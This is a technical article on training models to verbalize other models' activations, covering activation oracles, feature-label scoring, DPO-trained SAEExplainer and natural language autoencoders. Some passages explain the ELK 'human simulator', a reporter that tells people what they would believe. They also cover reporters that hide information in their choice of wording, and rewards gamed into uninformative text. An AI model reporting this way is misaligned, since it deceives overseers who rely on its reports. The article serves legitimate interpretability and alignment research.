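A harder test used models that had learned invented biographies of 100 fictional people. The team shuffled the details so that a person's name gave no clue to details such as their favourite food. Oracles for the open models, given activations recorded on the name alone, answered about 14% of questions correctly, up from about 5% without oracle training. The Claude Haiku 3.5 oracle reached 35%. The open models could answer more than 80% of questions when asked in the form they had learned, but only about 55% in yes-or-no form, so the activations may have represented their knowledge poorly.

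Variety in the training data helped. Karvonen and colleagues compared two mixtures of 400,000 examples, one with only questions and one in which 60% of the examples were token prediction. The second did better on most measures, despite having fewer questions. This is a little surprising, because predicting neighbouring tokens seems like practice at copying text, and the tests required more than copying.

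The oracles are often wrong, and they tend to answer even when they have little evidence, because their training never rewarded expressing doubt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a question can suggest an answer. An oracle asked whether the target represents the user as Russian may give a plausible guess, so an unprompted description that mentions Russian is stronger evidence. They observed such made-up answers in their own oracles, including ones initialized from NLA checkpoints.

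### Learning to predict the writer

Imitation has a limit that more data can't remove. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, described it before any of these verbalizers existed. Its example is an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show. Another part, the reporter, has access to the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on simple cases in which they can tell from the video what happened.

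Two very different reporters would give the same answers in this training, and so have the same loss, as long as the people labeling the examples are right. The "direct translator" puts the predictor's own information about the diamond into words. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video, and reports that. If the labelers make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces them.

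The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only when a person watching the video would be wrong. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a convincing picture in front of the camera. The predictor has to represent the trick to forecast the video correctly. The direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator reports that it is safe, because a person watching would think so. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the human simulator is one example of a wider problem, in which the reporter learns to work out answers itself instead of reading them from the predictor.

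A verbalizer is a reporter, and the target model takes the place of the predictor. The person labeling videos becomes whoever wrote the seed descriptions. For the Claude NLAs the problem is worse than in the vault, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote each seed from the text and never saw the activation. If T stands for the text, v for the activation and y for the seed, then the loss is lowest when

p(y | v) = Σ p(T | v) · p(y | T)

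where the sum runs over all texts T that could have produced v, and p(y | T) is the probability that Opus would write y about T. In other words, the perfect imitator works out which texts the activation could have come from and writes what Opus would say about one of them. It simulates the writer by design, even if every seed is an accurate account of its text.

The formula also predicts that the trained model will invent details missing from the activation. Suppose the activation encodes that a girl is giving things away but not her name. Opus could see the name in the text, so its seeds contain names and seldom describe one as unknown. The best imitator therefore picks a likely name and states it as fact. Chalnev's verbalizer made this kind of mistake when it turned Alice and her apples into Sarah and her marbles.

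Feature labels are less exposed to this problem, because their writers at least saw which texts make the feature fire. Random errors in the labels partly cancel out, as they seem to have done for Li and colleagues. But a verbalizer will learn any error the writer makes consistently, such as making labels too broad.

The evidence is mixed on how much real verbalizers simulate the writer. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues trained models to predict how the target's output would change if they replaced one of its activations with an activation from another text. Qwen3-8B got this exactly right in 64.0% of cases when explaining itself. A version trained without seeing the new activation still got 59.9%, so the model could answer most questions from the rest of the prompt. In the Taboo test, however, the oracle sometimes found the secret word, which a writer who saw only the text couldn't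 have known. Training by imitation can therefore teach a model to read activations to some extent, but we can't conclude from a low training loss that it has.

### Why a reward might help

One reply is that a direct translator may be easier to learn than a human simulator, because it needs only a kind of dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones, while the simulator needs a model of how people reason. Penalizing complicated or slow reporters might then favour the translator. Christiano and colleagues answer that the dictionary gets longer as the predictor becomes larger and stranger, while the model of a person stays the same size. For verbalizers, it is already unclear which is easier to learn. Li and colleagues speculate that so few examples are enough because the model reuses mechanisms it already has for turning activations into words. But a language model also has mechanisms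 for predicting what somebody would write about a text, so the simulator would be easy to learn too.

A better reply is to make the reporter's answers useful for something instead of relying on imitation. *ELK contest submission* proposes making the predictor forecast from the reporter's answers alone. A human simulator leaves out whatever a person wouldn't notice, so the forecasts get worse whenever that information matters. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a family of such proposals among 197 entries to a contest in early 2022. The most common version trained a second model to guess the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers. This is close to the reward NLAs used four years later.

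The Alignment Research Center also explained how it could fail. A reporter can pass information to the second model through its choice of wording, without changing what its answers mean to a person. Removing that freedom doesn't fully solve the problem, because the reporter can also encode information in made-up answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

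In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that feedback that depends only on an AI's behaviour, as this kind of reward does, can't guarantee that training produces an honest reporter, even if all the feedback is correct. An honest agent and one that simulates the evaluation can both do perfectly in training, so the feedback doesn't favour the honest one. The theorem doesn't establish how likely a bad outcome is, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine how a model arrives at its answers.

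The human simulator is a smaller problem when developers use seeds only as a starting point than when they treat the seeded model as a finished product. After the warm start, the Claude NLAs typically had an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, so text written in imitation of Opus already carried a fair amount of information about the activation. Reinforcement learning raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8. Some of that gain came from further training of the reconstructor, but the verbalizer can now also score higher than it would by merely predicting Opus if it mentions something in the activation that Opus would have missed.

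The verbalizer still has to mention a kind of content at least occasionally, because reinforcement learning strengthens text that the verbalizer already produces, and the KL penalty discourages large departures from the seeds. If no seed mentions that a model may suspect it is being tested, the verbalizer may almost never write this, and the reward will have nothing to reinforce. The seeds therefore need to cover many kinds of content in readable language, and gaps in coverage may do more lasting damage than wrong details.

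## Rewarding descriptions that predict when a feature activates

Developers can test a feature's label by running the target model on texts and checking whether the feature fires where the label implies it should. The result can then serve as a reward.

### Three ways to score a label

In simulation, the method from OpenAI's 2023 study, a model called the simulator guesses from the label how strongly the feature responds at each token of a text. The score is the Pearson correlation between the real responses a and the guesses s:

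simulation score = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σ (aᵢ − ā)² · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² )

The sums run over all tokens, and ā and s̄ are averages. The score is 1 if the guesses rise and fall exactly with the real responses, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The test texts are usually those that activate the feature most strongly, plus a few random ones.

In detection, a model reads the label and a mixed batch of texts, and picks out the ones that should make the feature fire. EleutherAI used 50 firing texts per feature, five from each tenth of its range of strengths, and 20 random texts on which the feature doesn't fire. The score is

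balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of firing texts found + share of non-firing texts rejected)

and guessing gives 0.5. A variant called fuzzing marks some tokens in each text and asks whether they are the ones on which the feature fires. The two can disagree. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, give the example of a feature labelled as verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because the judge recognized a marked "is" as the right kind of word. It scored only 0.43 on detection, because almost any text contains such a verb.

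Generation works in the opposite direction. A model writes N new texts from the label, the target reads them, and the score is

generation score = (number of texts whose strongest response exceeds T) / N

where T is a threshold. He and colleagues, who call this generative accuracy, use ten texts and set T to half the strongest response that Neuronpedia has on record for the feature.

Simulation is the most expensive of the text-reading methods. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge would cost about $3,600 for simulation and $590 for detection. They also had people rate how well 81 labels fitted their texts. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, so the cheaper scores matched human ratings about as well as simulation did.

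### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

A label can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad because it covers every text on which the feature fires (high recall) but also many on which it doesn't (low precision). The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it misses the cases with "won't" (high precision, low recall). OpenAI credits Leo Gao with finding a "don't stop" neuron during the 2023 study and with first noticing that the explanations were too broad.

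To see how these labels fare, suppose there are ten texts on which the feature fires once, six with "don't stop" and four with "won't stop". There are also ten on which it doesn't fire. These are either random texts without the word "stop", or near misses such as "the bus stop". Each text has 30 tokens, and the simulator and judge follow the label perfectly. Suppose also that a model asked to write ten texts with the word "stop" happens to write "don't stop" or "won't stop" in two of them. The scores are then:

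| Label | Simulation, random texts | Simulation, near misses | Detection, random texts | Detection, near misses | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With random texts, the broad label scores as well as the correct one on both simulation and detection. This is usual in practice because most features fire on less than 0.1% of the data, as Paulo and colleagues point out, so a random sample will rarely contain a near miss. Generation shows that the broad label is wrong, but it gives the narrow label a perfect score, because a model following that label never writes "won't stop".

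Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, found the same problem across the field. They tested 18 ways of scoring labels by checking whether each score fell when they made a correct label too narrow, by deleting half of its matches, or too broad, by adding false ones. Only five passed both tests. Pearson correlation passed, but it failed when calculated on the usual mixture of top-firing and random texts. Scores calculated only on the top-firing texts also failed, although showing people such texts and asking whether the label fits is perhaps the most common way to evaluate a label.

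Training on a reward makes these weaknesses worse, because it favors labels that exploit them. Rewarding simulation on random texts does not train a verbalizer to write "after 'don't' or 'won't'", and rewarding generation does not train it to mention "won't".

### Keeping the best of many labels

The simplest way to train on a score is to generate many labels, keep the best, and imitate those. Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce did this for all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024). Their explainer, GPT-4o-mini, wrote 50 labels per neuron from texts that made the neuron fire, without seeing its weights or direction. For one neuron in the last layer, the simulation scores of five sample labels ranged from 0.01 to 0.86. The lowest-scoring label was about technical information or official documentation, and the highest-scoring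 one listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB".

The team then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the top label for each of 2,000 neurons. With 50 attempts per neuron, the fine-tuned explainer scored as well as the original would with 150. For the published labels, they took the best of 25 attempts by the fine-tuned explainer, which cost about $0.046 per neuron.

Choi and colleagues also trained the simulator, because a large prompted one would have been too slow to score so many labels. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to output a number from 0 to 10 at every token, given the label and the text. They had no accurate labels to train it on, so they trained a first simulator on labels picked at random from GPT-4o-mini's attempts, used it to find the best attempts for new neurons, and trained a second simulator on those. Transluce later published a simulator that scores labels for features of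 Llama 3.1 8B in the same way.

On 100 neurons, the automatic labels had an average simulation score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for labels written by a human expert. The expert could see the simulator's score and revise, but made only about three attempts per neuron, while the explainer made 25. The fine-tuned simulator had also learned from machine-written labels, which might have led it to score such labels higher. With a simulator that was prompted but not fine-tuned, the gap was smaller, with averages of 0.38 for the automatic labels and 0.34 for the expert's.

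Choi and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned simulator can learn associations between wording and responses that people wouldn't recognize, and would then give high scores to labels that are less clear to a reader. They also scored labels on the 20 texts with the strongest responses and only five random ones, the same mixture that failed to rule out the broad label in the "stop" example. Choosing the best of 25 labels caused little overfitting to the texts used to choose it, as scores on fresh texts differed by only 0.04 on average.

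### Letting the target model choose

He and colleagues avoid the simulator in SAEExplainer (2026) by using the target's real responses as the score. Their verbalizer reads a feature's direction, which they inject in the same way as the Activation Oracles do, and starts as an instruction-tuned version of the target. After a warm start on Neuronpedia's default labels for 10,000 to 40,000 features, training continues on 5,000 to 10,000 features that it hasn't seen:

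1. The verbalizer writes six different labels for a feature.
2. Another language model writes four short texts, of 15 to 30 words each, from each label.
3. The target reads the texts, and each label's score is the strongest response that any of its four texts gets from the feature.
4. The label with the highest score becomes the preferred one. The rejected one is the best of the labels that score at least 15% lower or, if there are none, the label with the lowest score.

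The team drops a feature if no label gets a strong response or if its best and worst scores are within 10% of each other.

For example, suppose the six labels score 80, 74, 60, 31, 5 and 0. The preferred label is the one with 80, and the rejected label is the one with 60, since 74 is too close to 80. Because the rule picks the strongest label outside the margin, the rejected label often makes the feature fire too, though less strongly. He and colleagues nevertheless describe the rejected labels as plausible ones that fail to make the feature fire. Much of the training therefore teaches the verbalizer to prefer labels that activate the feature very strongly over labels that activate it strongly.

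Training on these pairs uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced as a replacement for reinforcement learning when the feedback consists of preferences. It pursues the same goal as ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but doesn't need a reward for each new text during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. Let x be the input (here, the prompt and the feature's direction), y a label, and r(x, y) its reward. The model that best balances reward against the KL penalty gives each label the probability

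π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the reference model, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, the ideal model multiplies each label's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

so a model's probabilities imply a reward for every label. Next, assume that the probability of preferring label w to label l is σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The Z terms are the same for both labels and cancel out. The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of this probability:

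L = − log σ( β · log( π(w | x) / π_ref(w | x) ) − β · log( π(l | x) / π_ref(l | x) ) )

Here π is the model in training. At the start it equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. He and colleagues set β to 0.1 in the first round. If training makes the preferred label ten times more probable and the rejected one ten times less probable, the term inside σ becomes 0.1 × (2.30 + 2.30) = 0.46, and the loss falls to 0.49. The loss doesn't depend on how far apart the two scores are, so a pair with scores of 80 and 60 counts as much as one with 80 and 0.

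After the first round, the improved verbalizer writes new labels, usually for the same features, and the team builds new pairs from them. This verbalizer is also the reference model for the second round. For the smaller verbalizers, each round of training takes about an hour on one A100 GPU, and building the pairs takes another three to four hours.

### What the training gained

He and colleagues tested SAEExplainer on 300 unseen features per layer. Its generative accuracy (in percent) was higher than that of every other set of labels at all six layers:

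| Target and layer | Activation Oracles | Neuronpedia default | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 20.3 | 21.0 | 40.0 | 38.9 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 27.0 | 27.8 | 49.4 | 49.3 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 31.2 | 33.9 | 55.7 | 54.5 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 21.8 | 27.9 | 49.7 | 46.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | 29.7 | 37.6 | 44.4 | 35.3 | 53.6 |
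| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 10.2 | 16.2 | 18.8 | 18.6 | 26.6 |

A verbalizer that began by imitating the default labels ended up scoring much higher than they do, more than twice as high at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The lead over Claude's labels is smaller, about 3 to 9 points. In the team's significance test for layer 15 of Llama, the lead over GPT-5 is 5.9 points, but the test uses a GPT-5 score of 52.5%, which is lower than the score in the main results. The score from the main results gives a lead of only 3.9 points.

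Generative accuracy is also close to the reward, because in both cases a model writes short texts from the label and the target responds to them. The team used a different prompt to write the test texts, so the verbalizer couldn't have adapted to its exact wording. Two other tests are less similar to the reward. For the input score, a model writes five texts that should make the feature fire and five that shouldn't, and the label passes if the feature responds more strongly on average to the first five. For the output score, the team amplifies the feature while the target writes, and does the same with two random features. A judge then has to pick which of the three sets of writing matches the label.

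SAEExplainer led on both scores at most layers. At layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, however, its input score was 84.3%, below the 86.3% that Claude and GPT-5 each scored. At layer 22 of Gemma 2 27B, its output score was 38.3%, behind GPT-5 at 40.0% and Claude at 39.3%. Guessing among the three sets would score 33.3%, so the labels from all three models give little information about how that layer's features affect the output.

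For layer 15 of Llama, the first round of DPO raised generative accuracy by 26% and the input score by 20 points, but the output score by only 5 points. After the warm start, the verbalizer labeled one feature from this layer "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the test texts written from that label made the feature fire strongly. After the first round, the label mentioned shipbuilding, ship classes and their fates, and 80% of the texts made the feature fire strongly. After the second, the label also mentioned the Royal Navy and the cancellation of ships, and all of the texts did.

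### What a maximum rewards

The last label may be exactly right. But if the feature also responds to cancelled ships of other navies, the extra detail makes it less accurate, and nothing in the training would reveal this.

For example, suppose the "stop" feature responds at strength 100 to "don't stop" and 60 to "won't stop". The narrow label always scores 100, because all four of its texts contain "don't stop". The correct label also scores 100 if at least one of its four texts contains that phrase. But if each text is equally likely to use either phrase, all four contain "won't stop" about one time in 16, and the correct label scores 60. The pair then trains the model to favor the narrow label. The correct label never scores higher than the narrow one, so over many features the pairs push the model toward labels that name only the strongest triggers.

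Taking the maximum is also lenient toward broad labels. If only one in five texts written from "the word 'stop'" makes the feature fire, at least one of four such texts will do so 59% of the time. Averaging over the four texts would fix this, but would favour the narrow label even more.

Weaker responses matter because they are much more common than the strongest ones and can have a different meaning. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose strongest examples are all about buffers, in the sense of something that separates or protects. A label based on these examples scored 0.74 on detection. Examples from the feature's whole range also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, and a label that covered them scored 0.93. Using SAEExplainer's maximum as the reward would probably favour the label about buffers. But labels based on the whole range aren't always better. For another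 feature, the explainer used examples from the whole range to write a vague label about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54 on detection. Its label based on the strongest examples was about food and scored 0.89.

The feature that fires on the programming language Dart shows the pull toward extremes most clearly. SAEExplainer's label names the language, its core library, a particular file, a class called "Zone", and the terms "async" and "Future". A model wrote one sentence containing nearly all of these, and the feature activated at 135.5, compared with the maximum of 80.6 recorded on Neuronpedia. Another feature fires on "Hates" in film titles. A sentence listing three such titles activated it at 12.4, more than four times its recorded maximum of 3.0.

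The result shows that the listed terms are real triggers, which is an improvement on the default label about web development. But the recorded maximum comes from a finite sample of ordinary text, where few sentences contain five Dart terms. A text designed to contain every trigger can beat that maximum even if the label misses most of what the feature normally responds to. He and colleagues are therefore too generous in taking these results as confirmation that their method goes beyond the limits of labels written by outside models.

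Tests on texts that shouldn't activate the feature could settle part of the question, but the study's tests are too easy because the prompt specifies texts completely unrelated to the label. For the narrow "stop" label, such texts would probably never include "won't stop", the one phrase that would expose the mistake. Low responses to these texts are therefore weak evidence, and SAEExplainer's weren't always the lowest. Its average was 1.19 at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.99 for Claude's labels, and 0.09 at layer 25 of Llama, compared with 0.04 for GPT-5's.

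A small human test is more convincing. Three people each saw labels for 50 features. Each label came with two similar texts, one that made the feature fire strongly and one that didn't make it fire at all. With SAEExplainer's labels, they picked the right text for 43.7 features on average, compared with 40.7 for Claude's labels and 31.0 for the default ones. Guessing would give 25. The other tests don't include such similar texts that fail to activate the feature, and the labels' extra detail evidently helps people tell them apart. But the test uses only strong responses, so it can't show whether the labels cover weaker ones.

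The effect on the target's output is the best check on over-fitting, because the reward never measures it. SAEExplainer's output score at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B was 71.0%, compared with 63.3% for both Claude and GPT-5, so training on responses to texts also improved how well the labels describe the effect on the output. But He and colleagues also varied how many labels the verbalizer writes per feature before they choose a pair, since having more candidates makes the selection for high scores stricter. As the number increased from two to six to ten, generative accuracy kept rising but the output score kept falling. They concluded that training strictly for the strongest response loses some of the feature's broader meaning, and settled on six as a compromise.

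Output scores are also a limited check, because a label can score low when it correctly describes the texts a feature fires on but not the feature's effect on what the model writes. Paulo and colleagues found features that are hard to explain by the texts they fire on but easy to explain by that effect, such as one that promotes words associated with reputation.

SAEExplainer's labels probably do better explain what makes a feature fire strongly, and the gain isn't just an artifact of the score. There is little evidence that they describe the feature's weaker activations any better. Scoring the labels by detection would test this directly, if the texts came from every tenth of the activation range and the non-firing texts included near misses. *Direct Preference Optimization* left open how over-optimizing a reward shows up under this kind of training.

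### When the best-scoring text describes nothing

An earlier system shows how far a reward based on a model's response to text can drift from useful description. Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024), in *If CLIP Could Talk*, studied vision-language models such as OpenAI's CLIP. These turn images and texts into vectors and learn to give matching pairs similar ones. To find out how such models represent, say, a breed of dog, they trained the language model Mistral 7B to write descriptions that the vision-language model places close to photos of that breed. Their method, EX2, describes categories of image, not single features. For a description d of a category with images D, the reward is

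R(d) = average over x in D of τ · cos( image vector of x, text vector of d ) − β · KL

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, and τ is a fixed scale. They used an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization, instead of preference pairs.

They ran this with seven vision-language models on six image collections. In 33 of the 42 combinations, the trained descriptions helped the model classify images better than a standard set of 80 generic phrases did. But in 26 of those 33, descriptions with no information about the category, such as an invitation to click to enlarge a photo, accounted for almost all the improvement or contributed considerably to it.

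With Google's SigLIP as the vision-language model, Mistral's descriptions lost information during training. Early on, Mistral described a Chihuahua as a small Mexican breed with large ears. After 800 batches, it wrote about a photo of "my Chihuahua dog Huey", who had died at the age of 16. By the end of training, it gave Huey's age at death as 11.

Esfandiarpoor and colleagues treat these texts as a discovery about the vision-language models, not as a failure of the reward. They suggest that SigLIP may favour such phrases because many of its training captions came from text that software extracted from images. In a preliminary test, adding "Click to enlarge" to a plain caption raised SigLIP's accuracy on dog breeds from 77.2% to 78.2%, while CLIP's fell slightly. So the reward did lead to phrases that SigLIP responds to, but a person learns nothing about Chihuahuas from reading about Huey.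 The sentence full of Dart terms is a milder case because those terms are at least about the right subject.

The KL penalty limits some of this drift. On collections of flowers and birds, when the team allowed twice as much divergence from the original Mistral, the share of informative descriptions fell in 10 of 14 cases. For the MetaCLIP model on the bird photos, the share dropped from 27% to 0.2%.

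## Rewarding descriptions from which the activation can be rebuilt

Developers can test a label on new texts, but a description applies to a single activation, so its reward has to come from that activation. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the verbalizer earns more reward the closer the activation the reconstructor rebuilds is to the original.

### Measuring the round trip

Let h be the target's activation, z a description that the verbalizer writes from h, and ĥ the activation that the reconstructor builds from z alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the two models to minimize

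L = average of |h − ĥ|²

where the average runs over activations from a large collection of texts and over the descriptions the verbalizer might write for each one. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, points out that training scales both vectors to length 1, so only their directions count:

|h − ĥ|² = 2 − 2 · cos(h, ĥ)

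A cosine of 0.9 gives an error of 0.2, and a cosine of 0 gives an error of 2. The description doesn't have to convey the original activation's magnitude.

An error of 0.2 is hard to interpret alone, because activations from the same layer often point in broadly similar directions. A reconstructor could ignore the description, always produce the average activation h̄, and still get a fairly low error. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) takes this strategy as its zero point:

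FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Perfect reconstruction gives an FVE of 1. If always producing h̄ leaves an average error of 0.8 and the NLA leaves 0.2, the FVE is 0.75. For a target whose activations are more alike, h̄ might leave an error of 0.4, and the same NLA error of 0.2 would give an FVE of 0.5. ceselder's *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* therefore warns against comparing FVE across models. Developers can also define the baseline differently. *nanoNLA gemma4 rl*, the model card for an NLA that reads Gemma 4, estimates that another definition would raise the NLA's FVE by about 10 percentage points.

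Nothing in L refers to English or to truth. Any string of tokens will do if the reconstructor can rebuild h from it.

### Two copies of the target

Both models start as copies of the target. The verbalizer keeps every layer and receives the activation through a placeholder in its prompt. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one h came from. It receives the description inside a fixed summarization prompt and computes a vector at the prompt's last token. A learned affine map (multiplication by a matrix, then addition of a fixed vector) turns this vector into ĥ.

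*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* explains that the map is useful because the reconstructor's vector and h lie in different regions of the same space, and the map carries one region onto the other. The reconstructor computes its vector while reading a description inside a prompt, whereas the target computed h while reading the original text.

Anthropic's NLAs mostly read a layer about two thirds of the way through the target, such as layer 53 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Cutting off the later layers makes the reconstructor smaller. kitft's *NLA Models* lists 71 billion parameters for the Llama verbalizer and 47 billion for its reconstructor. Each NLA reads and rebuilds one layer. Bazzani and Mossing tried having the reconstructor rebuild five layers of Qwen3-8B instead of one, but found no clear benefit.

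Both models need a warm start, in which the verbalizer learns to produce the seed description from the activation and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the seed description. Without this stage, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a token's embedding. The early runs that degenerated into garbled text could still gain FVE because the two models train together, and any code they both learn lowers the error.

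### One training step

After the warm start, each step of training goes as follows:

1. The training program draws a batch of activations that the target computed on ordinary text.
2. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation.
3. The reconstructor builds an activation from each description.
4. The program scores each description by its error and adjusts the verbalizer to make the better descriptions more probable.
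5. The program adjusts the reconstructor to lower its error on the same descriptions.

The last two adjustments happen in parallel. The program adjusts the reconstructor by ordinary regression, since it has the correct output for each description. The error changes smoothly with the reconstructor's weights, so the program can calculate which small change to each weight would reduce the error.

The same calculation fails for the verbalizer, because the error depends on its weights only through the words it picks. A tiny change to the weights might raise the probability of "recipe" from 0.30 to 0.31, but the description already written stays the same, and so does its error. Chalnev tried a smooth approximation to word choice, which would let the reconstructor's error propagate back into the verbalizer, but hasn't got it to work.

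Reinforcement learning uses the probabilities instead. Let p(z | h) be the probability that the verbalizer writes z, and let the reward be r(z) = −|h − ĥ|². The average reward is the sum of p(z | h) · r(z) over all possible descriptions. The gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p, so

gradient of average reward = average of r(z) · ∇ log p(z | h)

The program can estimate the right-hand side from a few sampled descriptions, without differentiating through the text. During each step, it treats the reconstructor as a fixed scorer. Lambert gives the general form of this rule, in which other weights can replace r(z).

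### Comparing descriptions of the same activation

The raw reward is a poor weight for the update because −|h − ĥ|² is always negative or zero, so the update would make every description the verbalizer had just written less likely, including the best ones. The errors would average out over a very large number of samples, but sampling takes the most compute. The usual remedy is to subtract an estimate of the expected reward. Proximal policy optimization normally trains another network to make this estimate.

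For their open-model NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which takes the estimate from the other descriptions of the same activation. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* traces the method to DeepSeekMath, a 2024 paper on training language models to do mathematics. Each description's weight is its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

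Consider again the activation at "add" in "Whisk the eggs, then add". Suppose the verbalizer writes four descriptions, and the reconstructor builds activations from them with cosines of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 to the real one. (The descriptions and cosines are invented.)

| Description | Cosine | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pancake recipe, with an ingredient or quantity next | 0.9 | −0.2 | 1.34 |
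| Cooking instructions that continue after "then" | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.45 |
| Instructions for mixing paint | 0.7 | −0.6 | −0.45 |
| A shopping list | 0.6 | −0.8 | −1.34 |

The average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the first description's advantage is 0.3 / 0.22, or 1.34 before rounding. The program then moves the verbalizer's weights in the direction

Σ Aᵢ · ∇ log p(zᵢ | h)

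which makes the first two descriptions more probable and the last two less probable.

A description's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so every token in the first description gets the same weight of 1.34. Even "pancake" gets this weight, although the sentence doesn't mention pancakes. If "pancake" doesn't affect reconstruction, it will appear about equally often in good and bad descriptions, and its gains and losses will roughly cancel over many steps. But the update for this one activation doesn't separate useful words from those that happened to appear beside them. Chalnev suggests scoring individual tokens, since the reconstructor's internal calculations contain information about how much each one helped.

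The drawback of dividing by the standard deviation is that it amplifies trivial differences when the descriptions are all about equally good. If the four cosines had been 0.801, 0.800, 0.799 and 0.798, the advantages would have been exactly the same. Larger groups and batches reduce this noise, which is partly why ceselder used about 500 activations per step with eight descriptions each. Bazzani and Mossing used 256 activations per step with eight descriptions each for 500 steps, so their verbalizer wrote about a million descriptions.

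### Two changes to the reward

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made two changes to this basic reward, one of which was the KL penalty. Bazzani and Mossing set its strength to 0.01, as did ceselder. That is ten times the value Hugging Face lists for DeepSeek-R1, a model that learned to reason through GRPO. A stronger penalty makes sense here because an unreadable description is useless to developers even if the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it, whereas a correct answer to a mathematics problem is useful however strange the reasoning looks.

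The other change, according to the blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, was to use −log |h − ĥ|² as the reward instead of −|h − ĥ|². In the example above, this changes the four advantages to 1.53, 0.19, −0.58 and −1.14. The best description's advantage rises and the second best's falls by more than half, because with a logarithm, reducing the error from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the reward as much as reducing it from 0.8 to 0.4.

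The logarithm is largely left over from early experiments. Gemma 3 27B occasionally produces activations that are far longer than usual, and their huge errors outweighed the others. The team added the logarithm to shrink these errors, but later began scaling every activation to length 1, which solves the same problem. In informal experiments, removing the logarithm made training slower and slightly lowered the scores on one group of tests, but the descriptions were substantially better written and more coherent at the same FVE. Developers who care more about readability than speed should probably leave it out.

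### How much training improves reconstruction

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that FVE grows roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of reinforcement learning steps, so each tenfold increase in steps raises FVE by a similar amount.

ceselder's run shows this pattern in detail. FVE on texts held out from training was 0.530 at the start, 0.657 after 10 steps, 0.726 after 100 and 0.775 after 590. The first ten steps brought more than half of the total gain. Much of this may be the reconstructor adjusting to its partner, because until then it had learned only from seed descriptions and had never seen the verbalizer's own writing. After that, a tenfold increase in steps added six or seven points. Each step took about 440 seconds on six B200 GPUs, so the next six or seven points would take nearly another month on the same machines.

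Other groups have had mixed results. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes training on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's published code, once with normal seeds and once with seeds that Claude had deliberately made false. The forum post *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* reports another run on Qwen3.6-27B, the model ceselder used.

| Target | Run | FVE after warm start | FVE after reinforcement learning |
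|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | 0.3–0.4 | 0.6–0.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | *How robust are natural language autoencoders* | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, false seeds | *How robust are natural language autoencoders* | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | ceselder | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* | 0.19 | 0.41 |

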